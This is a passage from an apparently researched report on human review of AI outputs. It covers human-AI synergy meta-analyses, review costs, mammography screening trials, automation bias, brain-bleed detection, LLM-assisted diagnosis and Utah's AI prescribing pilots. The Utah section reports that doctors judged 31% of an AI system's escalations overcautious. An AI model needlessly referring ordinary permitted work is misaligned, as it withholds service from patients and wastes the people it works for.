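A firm can also have people check a sample of an AI's outputs first to learn which outputs it can trust. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one AI component answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Experts first marked a sample of answers as acceptable or not. Cho and Sun then used a statistical test to choose the passing score and number of attempts that would automate the most work while keeping errors among the released answers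 below 5%. As the experts marked more answers, the share of questions the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that accepted answers with consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

People still had to answer three quarters of the questions, so the saving was modest. The guarantee also holds only while the system stays the same, so a firm that replaces its model every few months would have to keep paying experts to mark new samples.

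Escalation alone may provide most of the benefit of having a person and an AI work together. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI seemed confident.

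### What the pooled experiments found

Researchers can test whether a check helps without measuring d and f separately, by comparing the person and AI together with each alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them on older kinds of AI that classify or predict.

To combine results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people with AI average 75 points on a test, people alone average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.5. A positive g means the human-AI pair did better. They measured augmentation by comparing the pair with the person alone, and synergy by comparing it with the person or the AI, whichever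 did better alone.

On average, people working with AI did better at these tasks than people working alone (augmentation, g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (synergy, g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Two of the tasks show why the average hides so much. Both come from one study and used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

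| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference in results came from how people used its answers. In the bird task, people working with the AI scored 17 percentage points higher than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors (17 of the 27 points). In the hotel task, they scored 4 points lower than the AI alone. They must have replaced at least 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones, and more than that if they also corrected any of its errors.

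The same pattern held across the whole set. When people alone did better than the AI alone, g for synergy was 0.46, and when the AI did better, it was −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, and it is a problem for human review, because firms would like to run an AI that outperforms people with only light supervision, and the people supervising it may be worse at judging when to trust it.

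People are also less useful as reviewers if they make the same mistakes as the AI. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that someone who doesn't know how good an AI's predictions are can still be sure of gaining from a useful AI if its errors and their own are negatively correlated. This means that one tends to be too high when the other is too low. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a stronger AI or a weaker person. On forecasting and social science questions, they found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Telling the model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

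*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, reached much the same result with almost entirely new studies. AI agents searched the literature, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers. As of October 2026, g was 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average human–AI pair at about the 36th percentile of the better solo performer's scores.

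Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits a suspicion raised in the 2024 analysis that having both make the same decision may be a poor way to combine them. In more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to settle the question.

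The synergy figure is less certain than the augmentation figure. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, giving 171 comparisons, and those experiments may not be typical. Removing eight outliers shrinks g to −0.20. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. More than 90% of the variation in both measures reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so neither average predicts the result in a particular workplace well. The finding about divided work is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

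The update also counts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested are well behind those in use in late 2026. Newer models would probably raise the score of the AI alone, but it is unclear whether they would raise the human-AI pair's score by as much. If the 2024 pattern holds, synergy will get rarer as models improve.

Experiments may understate what people can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. The typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, without practice. In studies with feedback, g for synergy was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in those without, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The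 gap was wider among studies in which the AI explained its answers, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. Still, a clerk who hears from angry suppliers for years may learn when to distrust the agent in a way that someone in a half-hour experiment can't. But feedback in real jobs is patchy. The clerk will hear about a payment that never arrived, but perhaps not about one that was £300 too high.

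These averages are much stronger evidence against having a person decide every case than against escalation. They also mostly measure how well people do a task, not what the mistakes cost. The clerk who turned 100 wrong payments into 258 would lower a firm's accuracy and fail any test of synergy, but the firm should still keep the clerk if errors cost £10,000 each.

### What checking costs

Review can take up most of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes, and GPT-5's version beat the human one only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task whenever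 the model's version loses, the expected time in minutes is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

When an expert checks the AI's work, the speed-up falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold, or to 1.39-fold if the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5% of the time, would have made experts slower.

As Lijo points out, even a model that never failed would speed up this process by only about 3.6 times, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes reading each result. The better models released since GPT-5 bring a firm closer to that limit, but only quicker or less frequent review can raise it.

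Nobody timed experts working this way, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that reviewers recognise every bad result and never reject a good one. But the review times came from graders who were ranking several pieces of work, which may be slower than an ordinary check.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic failures, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. If GPT-5 fails on 61% of tasks, it fails catastrophically on nearly 2%. At $86 a review, checking every task would pay for itself by preventing these failures alone if each one cost more than about $4,700 and the reviewer caught them all.

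Human review can cost more than the AI. For an AI agent that handles customer service at a bank, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of variable running costs and computation at only 20 to 25%. The shares exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and doesn't publish the data behind these figures, so they are best treated as rough estimates for one kind of agent. McKinsey says computation takes a larger share in work such as writing code.

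If the figures are about right, halving review would cut the bank's variable costs by more than a third, compared with about a ninth from halving the price of computation. One way to reduce review is escalation, in which agents refer only some cases to a person. For opening new bank accounts, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agents' work, and estimates that the total cost per customer could fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

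A firm can also save money by having reviewers work faster, but then they catch less. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, the chance of finding an error after V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, an error costs 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it, and one that gets through costs 600 minutes later on. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should spend about 12 minutes on each draft when 10% of drafts contain an error, and about 4 minutes when 2% do. The catch rate falls from 92% to 58%, but 0.85% of drafts go out with an error either way. A better AI saves the reviewer time without improving the finished work, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time.

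Trusting the AI too much saves review time, but the missed errors can take up more time than was saved. With the same figures and a 10% error rate, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the firm loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in short company briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. A test of one AI model following stated costs is weak evidence about how people behave, but it matters to anyone planning to replace the human reviewer with a second AI.

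Making errors easier to find avoids this trade-off. The furniture maker could show the clerk each invoice beside its purchase order, with any differences highlighted. In Lijo's model, if that cut the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2, the best checking time at a 10% error rate would fall from 12 minutes to 7, and the share of drafts with an uncaught error would fall from 0.85% to 0.34%.

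## Breast cancer screening with one reader, two readers or none

Breast cancer screening is one of the few fields where researchers have varied how many people check each case and counted the mistakes. They have compared two radiologists per mammogram with one radiologist plus AI, and with AI reading some or all of the images first on its own. The AI in these trials is much simpler than an agent. It scores each mammogram for the likelihood of cancer and marks the suspicious areas.

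A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, often after two radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting. The second reader is there mainly to find cancers that the first missed, but rarely finds one. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings.

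Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody knows at the time which cancers the radiologists missed. Researchers have to wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. Some of these cancers were not visible on the mammogram, so missing them was not a mistake. But about 20 to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs when radiologists look back at the earlier images.

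### Removing the second reader

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, an AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above they could also see the AI's marks, but only after looking at the images without them.

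The trial removed the second radiologist from about 92% of the mammograms in the AI group. One radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second read the 7% that Transpara gave its top score. Just under 1% could not be scored by the AI and got ordinary double reading. Difficult cases could still go to a consensus meeting. The AI could not clear or recall anybody, so every woman still had a human in the loop. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group.

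Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard double reading group. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the AI group's was 12% lower. The evidence for a reduction is weak, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces the result as fewer missed cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20%, a limit fixed in advance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which makes a 20% rise unlikely but is compatible with a smaller one.

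Sensitivity was clearly better with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer that turned up over the next two years. Some of the remaining 65 may be slow-growing cancers that would have surfaced later, in which case finding them early could help. Others may never have harmed anyone. Lång and colleagues raise this worry about in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without.

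The trial also removed the second radiologist and gave the remaining one the AI's score and marks at the same time, so it can't show how far the marks made up for the missing colleague. The remaining radiologist was usually an expert. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience of breast imaging could read alone, and 14 of the 16 who took part had more than five.

### Removing both readers from low-risk cases

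A trial in Córdoba, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested a more automated arrangement with a version of the same AI. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms under the AI strategy, and two radiologists read each of the others with the AI's help.

The Spanish trial covered 31,301 women, and its AI strategy left about two thirds of the mammograms unread by radiologists. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Radiology Accuracy* (2026), a technology vendor's review, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The whole gain must have come from the mammograms that radiologists did read, because the AI strategy could not find a cancer in one it had already cleared. The strategy therefore reduced work by leaving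 radiologists out of most cases and improved detection by giving them AI support on the rest.

The AI strategy found more cancers but also led to more recalls. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a recall rate of 5.5% under the AI strategy and 4.8% under standard reading. That is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. IntuitionLabs says the increase exceeded the trial's non-inferiority limit, though accounts of the trial disagree on this. IntuitionLabs also notes that one co-author works for the AI's maker, although the trial disclosed no industry funding.

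No woman in Córdoba depended on the AI alone, because every mammogram also went through standard double reading. The researchers compared two screening strategies on the same women. This design is safe and efficient, but it doesn't test what happens once radiologists stop reading the images the AI clears, for example if the AI gets worse after a software update.

### An AI that reads first

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish trial, came closer to isolating what each radiologist adds. Two radiologists and an AI from the South Korean company Lunit each read 55,581 women's mammograms without access to the others' results (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged possible cancer, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. The researchers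 could then work out what would have happened with any combination of first readers.

| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

When AI alone did the first reading, screening found nearly as many cancers as with two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. The AI cleared the women it didn't flag without human review, but radiologists still decided whom to recall. They discussed all 3,162 women the AI flagged and cleared 2,301 of them. If the hospital had recalled everyone the AI flagged, it would have recalled almost twice as many women as it did under ordinary double reading.

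Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers. It also took 55,581 more readings and led to 680 more recalls of women who did not have cancer. That is about 3,700 readings and 45 false alarms per extra cancer. Adding a second radiologist found another eight cancers and took nearly 7,000 readings for each. The AI was still useful alongside two radiologists, because it alone flagged 19 of the 269 cancers at first reading.

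The recall figures for the AI alone may be too favourable. In the consensus discussions, the radiologists knew when two colleagues had already looked at an image and found nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flags, which would have made the AI look worse at finding cancer. It would also have reduced the AI's recalls. In a hospital where the AI read alone, the radiologists would not have their colleagues' verdicts, so they might find more cancers and also recall more healthy women.

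The trial also could not compare interval cancers between the arrangements, because every woman had all three readings. MASAI's two years of follow-up provide better evidence on missed cancers, but MASAI tested only the removal of a second reader.

### What a reading is worth at each score

MASAI was a large test of escalation in which the AI chose which cases a second person would read. The AI's scores separated cases with cancer from those without very well. Lång and colleagues report how many cancers radiologists found at each score level among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column uses their assumption that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour.

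| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | About 33 minutes |

In the formula for the value of review, the chance that the AI is wrong to clear a woman matters as much as the reader's skill. Radiologists found only about one cancer in every 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, so even an excellent reader can't find many cancers by reviewing them.

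If nobody had read those mammograms, the AI group would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, still more than the 203 found in the group with two readers throughout. The number of readings would have been roughly 80% below the standard instead of 44%. This is close to the Spanish strategy, and it suggests why that strategy could leave most mammograms unread and still find more cancers.

Whether a health service should do this depends on how short of radiologists it is. Missing a cancer is a very serious harm, so finding one early may be worth 100 hours of a radiologist's time. But a service that can't read every mammogram should skip the low-scoring ones first, because reading them also causes more false alarms for each cancer found than reading high-scoring ones. Among women scoring 1 to 9, radiologists recalled 440 and found 36 cancers, or about 11 women recalled without cancer for each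 one with it. At a score of 10, the ratio was one to one.

A careful reader might find more than the six cancers. The radiologists could see that the score was low and may have looked less hard because of it. They also had information that the AI lacked. Of the 440 recalls at scores of 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms that the women had reported, such as a lump. A service with no reader for low scores would need another way to identify those women.

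Removing people from the flagged cases would do much more harm. Radiologists recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with an AI score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. If the AI had recalled all 2,875, nearly 2,500 more women would have gone through further tests, and total recalls in the AI group would have almost quadrupled. If it had cleared them all, most of the cancers would have been missed. Even among the 490 women whose mammograms the AI rated in the most suspicious 1%, radiologists recalled only 189. They were instructed to recall women in that group unless the image was an obvious false alarm.

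At low scores, a reader mostly confirms what the AI already suggests. At high scores, the reader separates one woman with cancer from about 13 without, which the AI used in MASAI could not do by itself. How much the second reader added at a score of 10 is less clear, because Lång and colleagues don't distinguish the cancers the first radiologist found from those only the second found.

The sorting depends on where the cut-offs lie. ScreenPoint Medical had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but only 7% of the women in MASAI got a 10. That did no obvious harm there. A shift like this would be more worrying at a hospital that let the AI clear women without a human reading their mammograms, because a small change in the scores could put some cancers among the mammograms nobody reads.

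### When the AI misses a cancer

In the formula, the catch rate depends only on the reviewer, but it can fall when the reviewer sees the AI's assessment. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured it in ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with Lunit's AI six weeks later.

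The researchers deliberately overrepresented the AI's mistakes in the test, which included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms. The median reader found 71% of the missed cancers when working unaided, but 39% when the screen showed the AI's marks, none of which were on the cancer. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer pauses per second on those images, which is consistent with readers searching less carefully when the AI pointed to nothing.

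A hospital that estimated its radiologists' catch rate from their unaided work would therefore expect them to find 71% of the AI's misses, but they might find little more than half that many. This overestimate would matter most under an arrangement like MASAI's, where most mammograms have only one human reader.

The readers coped better with false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of them with AI and 21% without. The AI displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a wrong mark could carry a low score, which may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks scoring between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when working alone, compared with two when they had the AI. Such reassurance is useful when the woman is healthy, but it probably also explains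 some of the missed cancers.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had already published a similar warning in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes how 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better when the suggestion was wrong, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 45.5%. The wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, so these numbers overstate the danger to patients.

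Both experiments also made AI errors far more common than they are in practice. In the British test, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. All ten readers worked first without AI and then with it, so something other than the AI could have changed between rounds. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

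MASAI gives some idea of how much this matters in ordinary screening, since any cancers missed through automation bias would worsen the AI group's results. Lång and colleagues argued from the early results that the bias did no harm, because false alarms did not increase. That isn't very convincing, because the British readers raised fewer false alarms while missing many more cancers. The later count of interval cancers is more reassuring. If radiologists missed some cancers because they trusted the AI, its help elsewhere seems to have made up for most or all of them.

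Radiologists could still come to rely on the AI too much over time. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results might themselves encourage this. Radiologists who read fewer mammograms may also lose skill, as some endoscopists who worked with AI seem to have done. The radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted by Hall, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local mammograms, because even experienced readers may not notice when a software update has made it worse.

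Radiologists can also trust the AI too little. A follow-up to ScreenTrustCAD found that they relied differently on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the study's researchers thought this could reduce the benefit of AI in screening. A radiologist who distrusts the AI may falsely override it and dismiss a cancer it found.

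### Bleeding in the skull

Radiologists corrected nearly all of the AI errors in a study of brain scans. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) followed three commercial AI systems in 67 Moscow hospitals between 2022 and 2024. The systems looked for bleeding inside the skull, which can kill quickly. Radiologists could see the AI's results but didn't have to use them. Two experts judged a random sample of 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed a bleed.

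| | AI alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds missed | 45 | 12 |
| False alarms | 293 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 99.8% |

The AI was wrong on about 10% of the scans. At that error rate, a reviewer improves accuracy if their catch rate is more than nine times their false override rate. These radiologists far exceeded that ratio. They found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed and dismissed at least 289 of its false alarms, a catch rate of about 99%. They wrongly overrode at most 16 of its correct results, a false override rate of at most about 0.5%. Without them, hospitals would have had nearly four times as many missed bleeds and 73 times as many false alarms.

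The contrast with the British readers probably has several causes. The British test used cancers that an AI had missed, and even unaided readers found only 71% of them, so they were hard cases. Nearly a third of the Moscow scans showed a bleed, while only about one screening mammogram in 200 shows a cancer, and people search better when they expect to find something. The Moscow AI also raised a false alarm on about one in 12 scans, which must have discouraged anyone from accepting its results without checking. This distrust also had a downside, because the AI had flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed.

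The radiologists' score is probably a little too high. The experts who decided the right answers could see the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, which may have swayed them towards agreement. The study measured how much adding a radiologist improved on the AI alone, but no group of radiologists worked without AI, so it can't show whether the AI helped them. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes an American study of the same task that included such a group. Radiologists working alone did better than the AI working alone, and giving them the AI made them neither more accurate nor faster.

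## Doctors advised by language models, and prescriptions issued without a doctor

The AI in the mammography trials marks and scores images, while a language model can read a patient's whole history, suggest several diagnoses, argue for one and propose a treatment. Many American health systems have offered such models to doctors for advice, leaving the decisions to the doctor. In 2026, Utah began a series of pilots meant to let AI systems issue some prescriptions by themselves, with doctors withdrawing in stages.

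### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference works and web searches, and a random half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have had them in its training data. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders did not know which group each answer came from.

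The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. It beat the doctors without AI by an estimated 16 points, but the interval is wide (2 to 30) because the model did only the same six cases, three times each.

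Access to GPT-4 therefore did not clearly improve the doctors' performance in the trial, and the doctors who had it did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues had not expected this, and they warn against treating it as a reason to remove the doctor. Clinicians had already interviewed and examined each patient, selected the relevant facts and written them up. A model that reasons well from a tidy summary may do worse with a patient who forgets to mention a drug.

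The researchers also helped GPT-4 by refining their prompt over several attempts and giving the model each case in full, while the doctors got no training. Of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group, 16 used such tools less than once a month, and five of those had never tried one. The scoring may have favoured the model too, since it gave points for each finding listed for or against a diagnosis, and chatbots readily produce long lists. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the interval (0.9 to 4.0) is compatible with no effect.

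Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little from a model that scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting, sticking to a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions. These problems would need different remedies. Training might improve prompting, but a doctor who rejects good advice needs some way of telling when the model is right.

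AI systems have since done even better on written cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Microsoft-affiliated researchers in which a group of models working together correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were generalists working on cases chosen for being extreme, without a search engine or colleagues to consult.

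Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, objects that AMIE did this over text, with no real patients and no responsibility for outcomes. It concludes that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. Goh's trial fits poorly with that conclusion, because pairing doctors with a language model wasted most of the model's ability. The commentary accepts autonomy for simple, low-risk, high-volume tasks, and Utah's pilots mostly target such tasks.

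### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a state regulator to waive particular rules for one company, initially for up to 12 months, and monitor the results. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

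The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases for how doctors review the AI's prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a human is in the loop because a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal after the AI has sent it. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

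In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replies that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor was checking every refill. That addresses the concern about patients in April, but the board's argument applies most strongly to the later phases, when the doctor reads the case too late or not at all.

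Five months of data give some idea of what the doctors' review added. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 that a doctor wanted to hold, and it escalated about 87 that doctors thought it could have handled.

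It is hard to say how many of those 65 were real errors. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements between the AI and its supervising doctors as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. Doctronic's proposal claims that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, some of the 65 would have been approved in an ordinary clinic too. To judge the AI fairly, the state would need to know how often two doctors disagree about the same request.

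Utah has since tightened the terms. Doctronic's list originally covered nearly 200 drugs, from antihistamines to blood thinners, so 250 patients could have meant little more than one case per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

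A doctor's name stays on every prescription in all phases, but it provides much less accountability once the doctor no longer sees the prescription. Although the office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these doctors as untouched, in the Doctronic agreement the state promises not to enforce several of its professional conduct rules against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the company is responsible for operating and monitoring the system.

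### Acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes beyond renewals. Its app lets adults in Utah get a first prescription for mild to moderate acne without seeing a doctor. The patient fills in a medical history and photographs their face from five angles. The AI scores the acne and chooses among eight creams, gels and similar treatments. It can't prescribe pills. Fixed rules called hard stops are meant to block certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne, or send them to a doctor.

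HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% once a month. The state's FAQ adds that in the first stage two doctors must independently approve each prescription. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that to advance, Nolla must reach the required number of patients, and the AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops.

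A third company, Legion Health, has a pilot for renewing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy holds it to a stricter standard.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | New and repeat acne prescriptions |
| Doctor approves first | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
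| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Doctor then samples | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | Measured, with no figure in the original terms | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both of the other companies' tests, although the pilots may not count disagreements in the same way.

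The biggest change comes between the first two stages. Once the AI sends prescriptions directly, a doctor who reviews them a week later is auditing the system and usually can't stop the patient from getting the drug. Pharmacists still can, because they see that an AI issued the prescription and can refuse to fill it until they have spoken to a doctor. But a pharmacist probably has much less information than a doctor who has the photographs and the full history.

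Late review matters less for acne than it would for most conditions. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a doctor who spots a poor choice after a week can usually change the cream. The same delay would be far more worrying for a blood thinner. Because Nolla's drugs are low-risk, a looser check on its AI is justified, even though that AI makes a harder decision than Doctronic's does.

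HealthDay quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, who doubts that any AI can meet the standards required to practise medicine alone. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, worries about scope creep, in which a company changes an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla is exploring birth control, according to its chief medical adviser, who also hopes to treat acne patients from the age of 13. Good results with acne cream would be weak evidence of how safely the system could prescribe hormones.

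### What 100 or 500 cases can detect

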